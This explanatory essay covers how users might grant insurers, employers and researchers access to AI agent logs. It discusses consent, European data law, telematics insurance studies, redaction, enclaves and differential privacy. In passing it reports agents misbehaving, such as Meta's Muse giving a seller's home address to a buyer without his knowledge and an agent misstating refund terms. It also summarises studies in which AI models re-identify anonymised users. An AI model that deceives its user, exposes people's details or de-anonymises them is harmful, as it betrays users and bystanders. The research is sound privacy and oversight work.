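| Reader | I allow the claims and pricing teams at Example Mutual to read the logs described below. Contractors and other companies in the group may not read them. |
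| Logs | Sessions from 1 January 2027 in which my travel assistant searched for, booked or changed a trip, including tool results, times and usage counts. I may hold back any session, and Example Mutual will see how many I held back. |
| Purpose | I choose yes or no for each: settling my claims; setting my price; studying agent errors. Example Mutual may not use the logs for marketing or to train AI models. |
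| Duration | This grant ends on 31 December 2027. Renewing my policy does not renew it. |
| Onward sharing | None, unless a court orders it. Example Mutual may publish descriptions of agent errors without names or text from my logs. |
| Price | The standard price is €100 a year, and I get the same cover if I refuse. If I say yes to "setting my price", I pay €92 this year. My logs may then lower my renewal price by up to 15% or raise it by up to 10%. |
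| Errors | If Example Mutual finds that the agent misled me or exposed someone's information, it will tell me within 14 days. |
| Other people | I cannot consent for other people. Whoever holds the logs must remove their details before release where possible, and Example Mutual may not use any that remain to make decisions about them. |
| Withdrawal | I can withdraw at any time on my account page. Example Mutual will stop reading within one day and delete its copies within 30 days, except for sessions in an open claim. I will then pay the standard price for the rest of the year. |
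| Record | Example Mutual will keep the version of this notice that I saw and the time I agreed, and will send me a copy. |

The duty to report errors matters most for Ana, because an insurer that found the false message about her refund would have to tell her. Stating how many sessions were withheld lets her keep some private without making the rest look like a complete record.

Asking for consent more often wouldn't make up for a poor explanation. Actuarial Review's *Bumps in the Telematics Road* (2024) describes phone apps whose users had to consent twice before an insurer could see their driving scores, once in the app and again when they asked for a quote. Some users said they hadn't understood either request. An insurer could instead show Ana one of her own sessions, exactly as its staff would see it, before she decides.

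### Keeping the permission with the log

Software that decides whether to release a session must be able to check whether the user consented. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to attach the permission to the data. PegasusAI Studio is a website where scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared machines. It asks each user whether it may record the text of their conversations, and doesn't preselect an answer.

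The software adds a user's consent to every span, which is the record of one operation within a trace, such as a tool call. Before storing a trace, a central collector checks for the consent and removes the prompts, responses and tool call arguments if it is missing. If the software can't read a user's setting, it treats the user as not having consented. Users can change their answer later, and Studio then restarts the agent's software so that the change takes effect immediately.

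Studio still keeps some records of people who refuse, including the number of tokens and sessions, how long tool calls took, and whether a user asked the assistant for help after a failure. The operator of a shared computer has good reasons to want these figures. But similar data from a travel assistant could reveal how often Ana goes away, so the sample grant covers times and usage counts as well as text.

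Studio's users give a single yes or no to one organisation. For outside readers, each session would need to carry the grant's number, the reader's name, the permitted purposes and the end date. The collector would release a session to Example Mutual only if all four details matched the request. If Ana withdrew her consent, the collector would refuse the next request, but the insurer would still have the sessions it had already received. The contract would have to require the insurer to delete those, and someone would have to check that it did.

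Thareja and colleagues' case studies tested how well agents repaired and ran scientific workflows, but not whether content was stripped. An outsider could easily test this by refusing consent, typing an unusual phrase and searching the stored traces for it. With a hosted assistant, the developer would probably run the collector, so the test would be worth repeating.

### Employees

In Europe, an employer probably can't rely on Ana's consent to read the logs of her work trips. WP29, a group of European data protection authorities that advised the EU until 2018, concluded that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent". Except in unusual situations, the employer needs another legal ground.

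The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats unequal relationships the same way. Its *Recital 43*, as reproduced by the DPO Centre, states that consent shouldn't count where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation. Under *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), from WP29's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), any inappropriate pressure makes consent invalid. Employers may still rely on consent in limited situations, according to *Greek data protection authority fines PwC over unlawful processing of employee data*, by the law firm Birketts.

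An employer that asks staff for consent can't switch to another legal basis if they refuse. JD Supra's *The Hellenic DPA has issued an opinion regarding the appropriate legal basis* summarises the Greek authority's position that an organisation may not continue under a different basis once someone withdraws consent, and must tell people from the start which basis it relies on.

The usual alternative to consent is a legitimate interest, such as preventing unauthorised payments. The employer has to show that it needs to read the logs for that purpose and that its interest outweighs the effect on its staff. This would probably justify checking what the agent bought, but not reading every question Ana asked it. The employer can read only what it needs for its purpose, whether or not Ana signs a consent form.

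The same problem arises when the employer buys the insurance. The employer signs the grant as the policyholder, but the insurer reads requests that employees typed. The employer can agree to reveal its own business information, but it can't consent for Ana. An outside auditor could reduce the pressure on employees by asking them directly and not telling the employer who refused. The employer would still have to agree to release its confidential information.

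American protection can also be weaker at work. The order against GM covers cars that people own, lease or use for personal purposes, but excludes those that belong to businesses or fleets.

### Policyholders and the price of refusing

Ana can turn down an insurer more easily than an employer, but refusing may cost her money. Suppose cover costs €100 and the insurer takes €8 off if she shares her logs. If it later raises the standard price to €120 and the discount to €28, people who share their logs still pay €92 and those who refuse pay €20 more than before. The insurer can describe this as a bigger discount, even though nobody pays less.

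Under the GDPR recital, consent is presumed not to be freely given if a contract is conditional on it but can be performed without it. An insurer could reasonably argue that it needs the log of a disputed session to settle a claim, but it would find it much harder to argue that it needs a year of unrelated sessions to cover travel bookings. The sample grant therefore separates claims from pricing and keeps cover available to anyone who refuses.

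Maryland similarly bars insurers from making monitoring a condition of private car insurance, with a few exceptions, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025). When only some drivers on a policy agree to be monitored, most insurers give the others a neutral score. This is also a sensible way to treat someone who refuses to share agent logs.

Drivers who accept monitoring often save nothing. In Maryland in 2023, driving data lowered the price of 31% of monitored policies, raised it for 24% and left it unchanged for 45%, partly because some hadn't come up for renewal yet. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) accuses insurers of exaggerating the savings. Because an increase is fairly likely, the sample grant states how far the price can rise as well as the discount.

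Insurers in the survey commonly kept driving data for five to 25 years, and a few kept it indefinitely. A grant of consent that ends after a year would be of little use if the insurer could keep its copies for 25 years.

Refusing may also become more expensive. Matteo Carbone, an advocate of monitoring, told Actuarial Review that he expects all car insurers to require it within five or ten years and to treat people who refuse as "nonstandard" risks. If agent insurers did the same, Ana would still sign a grant but would have little real choice.

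### What happened when an insurer asked drivers

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on how people respond to such an offer. It studied more than a million drivers who bought policies from a large American car insurer in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car that recorded mileage, speed, harsh braking and night driving. Those who did had to complete about 100 to 150 days of monitoring within the first five months.

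The insurer gave drivers who joined an average of 4.6% off their first six-month premium, however they drove. Later discounts or surcharges depended on the driver's score. Customers knew the average and range of these adjustments but not how the insurer calculated them. Those who declined to join paid what monitored drivers would have paid without the adjustments.

#### Who agreed

Only about 10% to 20% of new customers completed the monitoring programme. Jin and Vasserman estimate that being monitored bothered the average driver as much as losing $93. The initial discount was worth only about $29 on the average premium, so most of the reward had to come from lower prices later.

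More than a quarter of the drivers who started didn't finish. Nearly all of them left during the first two months, when they could leave without penalty and the insurer was already telling them what discount to expect. If an insurer of AI agents let users preview their new price before releasing their logs, users who disliked the price might likewise withdraw.

Uptake also depends on who gets the offer and when. In Maryland, 13% of all car policies at the surveyed insurers included monitoring in 2023, up from 9% two years earlier. Carbone reports uptake between 46% and 70% at six of the ten largest American insurers, but only among new customers who buy directly from the company. People shopping for a lower price are easier to persuade than those whose policy renews automatically. An agent insurer might therefore get many more grants of access to logs by asking when it sells the policy.

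A refusal reveals little about the person. Lin distinguishes people who dislike being watched, even when they have done nothing wrong, from those who expect the data to count against them. Jin and Vasserman found that safer drivers minded monitoring less, so both motives may have affected who agreed to be monitored. An insurer that assumes everyone who refuses is a bad risk would overcharge some careful drivers who value their privacy.

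#### Safer drivers or safer driving

In their first six months, monitored drivers made about 32 liability claims per 1,000 people, compared with 45 for unmonitored drivers. Monitoring may have made people drive better, or better drivers may have been more likely to agree to it. Jin and Vasserman could separate these effects because the device was removed after the first period. They compared the same drivers during and after monitoring, and used the unmonitored drivers to account for other changes over time.

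After adjusting for drivers' characteristics, claims among monitored drivers rose by about six per 1,000 once monitoring ended. Claims among the others fell by about three over the same time. The effect of monitoring is the difference between the two changes:

6 − (−3) = 9 claims per 1,000 drivers

Monitored drivers made 23% fewer claims during the period with the device than afterwards. Because the device was in the car for only part of that period, Jin and Vasserman estimate that full monitoring would have reduced claims by about 30%. They repeated the comparison for later periods, when nobody was monitored, and found no similar change.

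With the same adjustments, the total gap between the two groups in the first period was 14 claims per 1,000. Safer driving accounts for nine of the 14, or 64%. The other five come from selection, meaning that the people who joined were already safer than the insurer could tell from their age, car and record.

Selection is a serious problem for an outside check on agents. A researcher who saw only the monitored drivers would have underestimated the claim rate for all customers by about a quarter. Users who share their agent logs could be unusual in the same way, perhaps because they give their agents simpler tasks or check the results more carefully. More logs from similar volunteers wouldn't correct the error, though a reader who knows the opt-in share can at least put limits on its size.

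#### Could an agent's user respond as a driver does?

Ana has less direct control over the risk than a driver, who can slow down. She can't stop a model from making up a refund policy, however closely the insurer watches, but she can require the agent to ask before it pays, remove its access to her inbox, check the fare herself or switch to a more reliable product. An employer can make these changes for all its staff at once, so business customers would probably respond more than individuals.

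The drivers also received prompt feedback, including text messages and a device that beeped when they did something that counted against them. Ana wouldn't know she needed to change anything unless the insurer told her what it had found. Jin and Vasserman can't separate the effect of knowing about the monitoring from that of the money, so it isn't clear whether feedback without a discount would be enough.

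Ana can also evade monitoring more easily. If she expects a risky task to raise her premium, she can give it to another agent whose logs the insurer doesn't see. The monitored sessions would then look safer even though the number of accidents hadn't changed. The insurer could detect some of this by comparing her claims with her logs, but only if the policy also covered the other agent.

For these reasons, the 30% reduction is a poor forecast for agents. It may be too high even for drivers in general, because Jin and Vasserman suspect that people who refuse monitoring are less able to change how they drive.

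Their model also suggests that consumers would be worse off overall if the insurer had to make its monitoring data public. Competitors could use the data to attract the safest drivers, so the insurer would have less reason to pay for monitoring, and fewer drivers would take part. This is an argument against making Example Mutual publish Ana's risk score. It applies less to a description of a fault in the travel assistant, because competitors couldn't use that to pick out good customers. An insurer could therefore share such findings and still keep most of the advantage it paid for.

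### Who owns crash data

Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, which appears in govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, the data in a car's event data recorder (crash recorder) belongs to the car's owner or, if the car is leased, to the lessee. With four exceptions, nobody else may read the data without that person's consent.

| Who may read the data without consent | Condition | Possible equivalent for agent logs |
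|---|---|---|
| Anyone a court or similar authority authorises | The data must meet the authority's standards for evidence | Disclosure in a lawsuit |
| Federal safety investigators and inspectors | They may not disclose the owner's identity, or the vehicle's number except to its manufacturer | A public body that investigates agent incidents |
| People assessing or arranging emergency medical help after a crash | None | A bank stopping a fraudulent payment |
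| Traffic safety researchers | They may not disclose the owner's identity or the vehicle's number | Safety researchers using logs without names |

The exceptions are narrower than those in GM's order and, apart from the one for research, would work well for agent logs. A crash record contains speeds and pedal positions, so removing the owner's name and the vehicle's number leaves little that identifies anyone. But an agent log without Ana's name might still include her address, her travel dates and a letter from her doctor.

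The Act's weakest point is what it accepts as consent. The owner can consent to data retrieval for any purpose, in writing, electronically or in an audio recording. Agreeing to a subscription is also enough if the subscription describes how the company will retrieve and use the data. A company could meet this requirement with a paragraph deep in its terms of service, which the FTC's later definition of consent would not allow. The Act covers only the crash recorder, so it gave GM's customers no ownership of the locations that OnStar sent every three seconds.

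Owning her log would help Ana less than owning a recorder's data helps a car's owner, who already has the recorder. The developer of a hosted assistant would still hold Ana's log, so a law for agents would also need to require the developer to hand it over.

A car's owner may not be the person who was driving it. The law firm Hirst Applegate points out that the Act requires permission from "an owner", who need not have owned the car when it crashed. So an insurer that takes over a wrecked car after paying a claim might be able to authorise access to the previous owner's driving data.

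### People in the inbox

Agent logs often contain information about people other than the user. If Ana's agent searches her email for a frequent-flyer number, the results may include a colleague's message about an illness. Ana can let Example Mutual read what she wrote, but she can't consent for the colleague.

*AI Agents' Access to Personal Information Raises Privacy Concerns* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how a Toronto man named Matt Robb let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed to a sale, gave the buyer Robb's home address and told him that Robb was there. The buyer turned up late at night. Meta told Robb that the agent could share his address because of permissions he had granted when he first gave it access to his profile.

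An insurer or safety researcher would learn a lot from that session, and Robb might be glad to share it. But the log would also contain the buyer's side of the conversation, and the buyer had no reason to think an insurer would read it. Robb could ask the buyer for consent, but asking everyone whose messages an agent finds in a busy inbox would be impractical.

Most of the car insurers in the Maryland survey seek consent from each driver, but some that install a device in the car leave the decision to the policyholder, and the device then records anyone who drives. Some insurers also let an adult consent for a minor on the policy. An agent log can reveal more than the braking and speed of one person who borrowed a car, because it can include details of the private lives of dozens of people who never used the agent.

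In Europe, a reader would need a legal ground other than Ana's consent to read the colleague's information. A legitimate interest in investigating agent failures might be enough if the reader sees only what it needs, but the GDPR has stricter rules for health information. A grant can help by excluding sessions in which the agent opens an inbox, unless the user releases them one at a time.

Leaving bystanders out of every log would also leave out some of the harm done to them. The colleague whose passport number was leaked would probably want someone to read the log, but only Ana can grant access. The sample grant requires Example Mutual to tell Ana about the leak, and she can then warn the colleague. This protects the colleague only if Ana agrees to the grant.

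## Protecting private information in the logs

The sample grant requires whoever holds Ana's logs to remove other people's details where possible before an insurer reads the logs. Software can usually find a colleague's name and email address, but it is much less likely to detect a description that identifies the same person, such as "the only Finnish speaker in the Lisbon office".

### What one session can expose

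| Information | How it gets into the log | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access keys | The user pastes one, or a command prints one | Log in as the user |
| Source code and business plans | The agent opens files to do its work | Copy a product or look for security holes |
| Health and financial details | The user asks about them, or the agent finds them in an inbox | Refuse cover or raise a price |
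| Other people's messages | A search of the inbox returns them | Learn about people who never agreed |
| Working habits | Every entry has a time | See when an employee starts, stops and gets stuck |

Credentials are the most urgent problem, because anyone who finds a working key can use it immediately. The user may not know that the log contains one. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes an agent session in which a debugging command listed the programs running on a computer. The list included a key for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which became part of the transcript. But according to *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), security professionals routinely paste live credentials into an agent they know is logging them, because they need the speed to stay competitive.

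A leaked key can also spread widely. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* traces a key that somebody pasted into a ChatGPT conversation. WildChat, a public collection of chats, captured the conversation, and the key then appeared in 1,131 public datasets. Deleting the original would not have removed the copies. The owner could make them all harmless by cancelling the key, but that isn't possible with a leaked diagnosis or home address.

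### Why removing names is not enough

Most redaction software looks for patterns, such as the format of a phone number or of a particular company's access keys, and misses whatever doesn't fit them. For example, according to the documentation for *NovaFabric*, the recording system with independent witnesses, its scanner doesn't cover passwords, database connection strings, several kinds of access token or personal data in general. Users have to add a separate tool for personal data.

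Even if the software removes every name, the way someone works can reveal who they are. Pham, Sheils and colleagues tested this in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), using a collection of coding-agent sessions called SWE-chat. The dataset's makers had already used two tools, Presidio to remove names and contact details and TruffleHog to remove credentials (*SWE-chat*, 2026). Pham and colleagues also removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names. They then turned each user's prompts into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and matched recent sessions to the most similar older ones whose authors they knew.

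This method correctly identified at least one session for 50% to 75% of about 30 users. At the chosen threshold, it also wrongly matched up to 10% of users who weren't among the known authors. For ordinary chats in WildChat, with hundreds of known users, the success rate was at most about 10%. Rewriting the prompts to disguise their style made little difference.

The attack requires older sessions with names attached, which most strangers don't have. Example Mutual could attempt it if Ana shared her logs with the company under her own name one year and contributed to an anonymous study the next.

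A stranger can use the web to work out who a user is. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews from public information about real people, without stating who they were, and asked AI models to name them. The strongest models named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Wen and Li then took a sample of interviews in which models had identified the person, and masked the remaining names of people, places and organisations. In 85.3% of these, at least one model still identified the person. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the average success rate, although some models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors.

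These people were easier to find than most because they had all introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to a web page about their work. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The risk is much higher for people whose work is public and unusual. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined 24 of the scientists' interviews and linked six to specific published research using a few plain-language prompts.

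Agent logs contain similar clues, and many sessions from one person contain more. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an AI agent with web access correctly named the person who wrote a set of masked ChatGPT conversations, who belonged to a group of at most 12 people. The agent combined the location, employer, research topic and dates in the conversations, none of which would have been enough alone. A reader who promises to remove names should therefore also promise not to try to identify anyone.

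### Five ways to limit what the reader sees

Stronger protections generally leave the reader with less evidence, although a badly designed one can lose evidence without protecting anyone.

| Protection | What the reader receives | What the reader gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Text without the details that software recognised | Evidence that depended on those details |
| Metadata only | Times, sizes, counts and tool names | The wording of every message and tool result |
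| Questions without the logs | Group descriptions and totals | The chance to check an answer against a session |
| Enclave review | Whatever an approved program may release | The freedom to browse and follow a hunch |
| Differential privacy | Counts with random noise | Individual cases and rare events |

#### Redaction and metadata

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much privacy redaction provides and how much evidence it destroys. They simulated data-processing jobs with deliberate faults, such as returning the wrong customer's records. A diagnostic program then read the log and tried to repair the fault.

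Ordinary redaction hid the identities of both the customer in the request and the owner of the records, so the log no longer showed whether they matched. The program missed all 60 faults that involved the wrong customer's records. An attacker with a list of 32 possible customers could still pick out the right one in 225 of 240 runs, because identifying details remained elsewhere in the log, some in encoded form.

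The same attacker identified nobody from metadata, but the program repaired only 95 of 190 faulty outputs with it, compared with 120 from redacted logs and all 190 from full ones. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could still identify the customer from the row counts alone in 97 of the 240 runs. Similarly, an employer who knows when Ana was travelling could identify her from the times of her sessions.

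Two other methods kept all 190 repairs and defeated the attacker who had the list. One replaces each identity with the same pseudonym throughout the run, so a reader can still compare records. In the other, the log's holder makes the comparison and reports only the result. For Ana's booking, the report might read "refund terms in the agent's message match the site's answer: no". The insurer would learn about the error without seeing where she was going.

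Reporting only the result of a comparison requires someone to think of the right comparison in advance, and the reader has to trust whoever made it. Pseudonyms let the reader make comparisons that nobody planned. When Xu, Wang and colleagues tried a second diagnostic program, it handled all 42 faulty cases with pseudonyms and 39 with reported comparisons. But in one of the three jobs, pseudonyms made it easier to tell that two logs concerned the same customer. The data was synthetic and the software could recognize every format in which an identity could appear, so neither method would work as well on a real inbox.

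Redaction should also depend on who will read the log. A claims handler needs to see Ana's fare, while a researcher counting false statements doesn't. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tested this idea on messages between agents. Presidio reduced leaks from 96.7% to 35.5% but let through only 34.7% of the information the recipient was entitled to see. A filter that considered the recipient reduced leaks to 29.25% and let through 94.1% of that information. The 94.1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only ten of the test scenarios contained anything the recipient was entitled to see.

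#### Asking questions without receiving the logs

If a reader wants to know how often agents misstate refund terms, the holder of the logs can have a model check each session for misstatements and release only the totals. The reader then doesn't need to see the individual bookings.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that three outside research teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR, studied conversations with Claude without seeing them. Each team wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A tool called Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio) grouped similar answers, described each group and dropped any group with too few conversations or accounts. The paper also reports that the researchers were free to publish unflattering results.

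This privacy protection meant that the researchers could not read the conversations to check the answers, so they could miss it when a badly worded question put conversations in the wrong category. If they ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation and give it no way to answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in all of them. The groups practised on WildChat, where they could read the text, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on real Claude conversations.

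Anthropic also ran the queries, reviewed every group description and made the final decision about what to share. It removed or edited less than 5% of the groups in each study, mainly those that described how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. These controls are a reasonable precaution, but they mean outsiders can't check the logs independently of Anthropic. The pilot also excluded business customers, whose agents often have the most access to money and private files.

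Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), they failed, but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes a more successful attack, which the researchers ran against their own copy of the tool. They assumed an attacker who could add conversations to the data and knew a person's age, gender and one symptom. The published summaries revealed that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The medical conversations were synthetic, and the attack worked less often when the tool analysed more conversations.

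Anthropic considers such an attack far too difficult to be worthwhile, because it reveals the dates of a study only afterwards and samples from an enormous number of conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know about a study in advance. Anthropic is probably right about the pilot, which involved three trusted groups. The objection becomes stronger if hundreds of insurers and auditors can submit questions. In that case, a guarantee that doesn't depend on guessing what an attacker can do would be better.

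#### Review inside an enclave

An enclave is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the company operating the computer can't read it. An outsider can also check which program the enclave is running, through the attestation described earlier. An insurer's program could therefore read Ana's log without the insurer's staff seeing it, and the developer couldn't secretly change the program.

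Google uses enclaves in this way to study how people use its AI features. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe the process:

1. The user's device encrypts the data and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it.
2. A key service, which runs in its own enclave, gives the decryption key only to those programs.
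3. A small language model reads each upload separately and sorts it into a category.
4. Another program counts the categories and adds random noise.
5. Only the noisy counts leave the enclave.

Google publishes the source code and records each approved version in a public log, so outsiders can check what the programs do. In one application, Google sorts transcripts from its Recorder app by topic. The policy resembles a grant that the computer enforces. Ana's grant could similarly require a program to release only the number of false refund messages.

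Even when an enclave is used, the size of an encrypted file or the time a program takes to process it can reveal something about the contents, and Cheu and colleagues don't yet prevent this. The model that Google used in production had only about four billion parameters and might miss a subtle contradiction in a long agent session. Google is adding graphics processors that can run larger models securely.

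Most tests for outside audits so far have examined models instead of logs. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs safety tests in an enclave and publishes signed results. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, from OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, describes a pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute that used an open model in place of Anthropic's own. OpenMined has since helped two outside evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, test a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see their prompts or the responses.

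*Auditor in a box* proposes running an open model in an enclave, either to check a developer's internal practices repeatedly or to monitor customers who have zero-retention contracts. Some of these customers might accept safety checks on these terms, because they could verify what the model was looking for and the developer still couldn't read their sessions.

This could also make outside review faster. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) notes that researchers who want a company's data typically have to sign long legal agreements, work in a secure building or accept strict limits on their questions. An approved program could replace some of these requirements, but a reader who noticed something odd in the results would need approval for a new program before looking further.

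#### Counts with differential privacy

An enclave hides the logs, but an exact count can still reveal something about one person. Suppose an employer sees that 190 sessions caused severe harm in a month when Ana used the agent, and that the count drops to 189 when her sessions are excluded. The employer can work out that one of the 190 was hers.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the results. Let D be a set of logs and D′ the same set without one user's data. A method is ε-differentially private if, for every possible set of results R,

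P(result from D is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in R)

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much anyone's data can affect what the reader sees. At ε = 1, including Ana can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 0.1, it can make it at most 11% more likely, so the reader learns almost nothing about her.

For a count, the usual method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and makes large errors exponentially less likely than small ones. Its scale, b, sets the typical size of the error:

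b = k / ε

Here k is the largest number of sessions that one user can add to the count. If each user contributes one session, k is 1 and the scale is 1/ε. About 95% of results fall within three times the scale of the true count. For a true count of 190:

| Sessions allowed per user (k) | ε | Scale (b) | Range containing 95% of released counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 187 to 193 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 160 to 220 |
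| 50 | 1 | 50 | 40 to 340 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 500 | −1,308 to 1,688 |

With one session per user, both results are useful. An insurer would hardly care whether the true number was 187 or 193, and even a range of 160 to 220 would show whether severe sessions had doubled. With 50 sessions per user, there has to be enough noise to hide whether one person accounted for 50 of the 190, which makes the result at ε = 0.1 worthless.

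The noise doesn't grow with the number of users, so it matters less in larger studies. An error of 30 is 16% of 190 but only 0.16% of 19,000. A study can also count at most, say, five sessions from each user, which reduces the noise scale at ε = 1 from 50 to 5. But if the worst failures are concentrated among a few heavy users, the limit will hide many of those failures. Google's system estimates a suitable limit from a random part of the data, aiming for about the 83rd percentile of what people contribute.

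Google's system currently applies ε to each upload separately. If Ana made 50 uploads, each with an ε of 0.1, the combined limit could be as high as 5, which allows her uploads to make a result up to 148 times as likely. ε also adds up across repeated questions, so ten counts from the same logs at ε = 0.1 each use a total of 1. The key service therefore tracks how often a program has used each upload, and the operator can't reset that record without also destroying the keys.

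Differential privacy can protect more than simple counts. *Urania* (2025) uses it to produce summaries of what people ask chatbots, with a formal privacy guarantee that Clio lacks. But every version deliberately hides individuals. If an agent caused three disasters in a month, a count with an error of up to 30 wouldn't reveal them, and Ana couldn't learn from any count that her ticket was non-refundable.

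### Opening a session only when necessary

A combination of these methods would let an insurer monitor a large number of sessions and still investigate the few that matter:

1. An approved program reads every session covered by a grant inside an enclave. It compares the agent's messages with the tool results and looks for leaked credentials, unapproved payments and other serious faults.
2. The insurer receives monthly counts with differential privacy. It can see whether false refund messages are becoming more common, but not whose sessions contain them.
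3. If a user makes a claim or the program finds a serious fault, the system opens that session. The reader sees the full text of the relevant part, with pseudonyms for bystanders, and the system records who opened it and why.

The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the third stage, because a flag on Ana's session reveals something about her. The program should send the flag to her first and let her decide whether to open the session to outsiders. An insurer might want an exception for emergencies, but the grant would have to include it.

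False alarms could undermine privacy by leading to requests to open harmless sessions. Suppose 190 of 100,000 sessions are severe, and the program catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the others. It would flag 171 severe sessions and 998 harmless ones, so about 85% of the people asked to open a session would have had no serious problem. The enclave should run a second, more careful check before the user is asked.

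The insurer also needs a way to find what the program misses. Users could agree to open a few randomly chosen sessions that the program had passed. They would give up some privacy, but otherwise the insurer couldn't check the program's results against the sessions, just as the researchers in Anthropic's pilot couldn't check Claude's answers against the conversations.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, suggest giving each audience a different view of the same record. An auditor might need the permissions and approvals, while a bystander needs to know only which action involved them, who was responsible and how to get it corrected. The colleague whose passport number went to the wrong website could then receive a warning without reading Ana's inbox.

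Google's system covers most of the first two stages for short transcripts, and the third resembles an ordinary insurance investigation. Agent sessions are longer and more varied than those transcripts, so the automated check is the least proven part.

### Lawsuits and lost privilege

Sharing a log creates another copy that a court can demand. Pham and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warning that if a user's sensitive chats become relevant to a lawsuit, "we could be required to produce that". Companies face the same risk with their agents. At a privacy event covered by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Snap lawyer Justin Webb said organisations should consider whether logs of an agent's decisions could become evidence in litigation.

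A court order to preserve logs could override the promise in Ana's grant to delete her sessions within 30 days. In May 2025, in the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. That order stopped applying to new chats in September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who weren't parties to the case. A district judge upheld the November order in January 2026.

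Logs may also contain legal advice. American law generally protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers (attorney-client privilege) and material prepared for a lawsuit (work product). In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled that neither protection covered documents a defendant had made with Claude, because Claude isn't a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data, and the defendant's lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude. The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan treated the ChatGPT work of a woman representing herself as protected work product. Neither decision binds other courts.

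Sharing a log with an outside reader could weaken the user's legal position. If Ana's agent finds a letter from her lawyer and she shares the session with the insurer Example Mutual, an opponent could argue that she has waived attorney-client privilege. Work-product protection usually survives disclosure to a friendly outsider but not to an opponent, and an insurer that disputes her claim may count as an opponent. The grant should exclude sessions that contain legal advice. It should also require the insurer, where the law allows, to warn her about any legal demand for her logs before handing them over.

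An insurer that has received only noisy counts has little to give a court, but a court can still order whoever holds the original logs to produce them.

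## Getting access when the developer objects

Even with Ana's signed grant, Example Mutual may receive nothing, because the log of her hosted assistant is on the developer's servers. A developer may refuse to release it for good reasons, commercial reasons, or both.

### The developer's reasons

A log can contain trade secrets. The system prompt, the standing instructions that open a session, may reflect months of work on how the agent should search and when it should ask for approval, and a rival could copy it in minutes. But a reader investigating Ana's fare needs to see the prompt to check whether the developer instructed the agent to describe every fare as refundable. A confidentiality agreement can protect the prompt, as it does when a company shows its accounts to an auditor. Some system prompts are also already public. Anthropic began publishing those of its Claude apps in 2024.

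Rivals can also train their own model on another model's output, which is called distillation. The risk is greatest for written reasoning. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained a model to do well at competition mathematics using only 1,000 worked examples whose reasoning came from Google's Gemini. An auditor could easily hold 1,000 sessions. But a rival can collect ordinary messages and tool calls by opening an account, so this objection justifies withholding the reasoning and little else. A grant can also forbid training, as Ana's does.

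Every extra copy of the logs gives thieves another target, and customers may blame the developer if a small auditor loses its copy. The developer can reasonably check a reader's security before sharing them. *We Need to Control Personal AI Data* (Riley, 2025) proposes that both sides of a transfer vet each other using documented procedures. Riley runs the Data Transfer Initiative, which builds tools for moving personal data between services. The vetting needs published criteria and a deadline, or a developer could prolong it until the logs expire.

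Cost is a weaker objection, at least for storage. If a session's log is one megabyte, a million logs fit in a terabyte, which costs roughly $23 a month to store at common cloud prices. Handling requests costs more, because staff have to confirm who is asking and remove other people's details. A modest fee could cover this, but a high one would have the same effect as a refusal. Ana saves €8 a year by sharing her logs for pricing, and an insurer probably wouldn't offer that discount if it also had to pay the developer €10.

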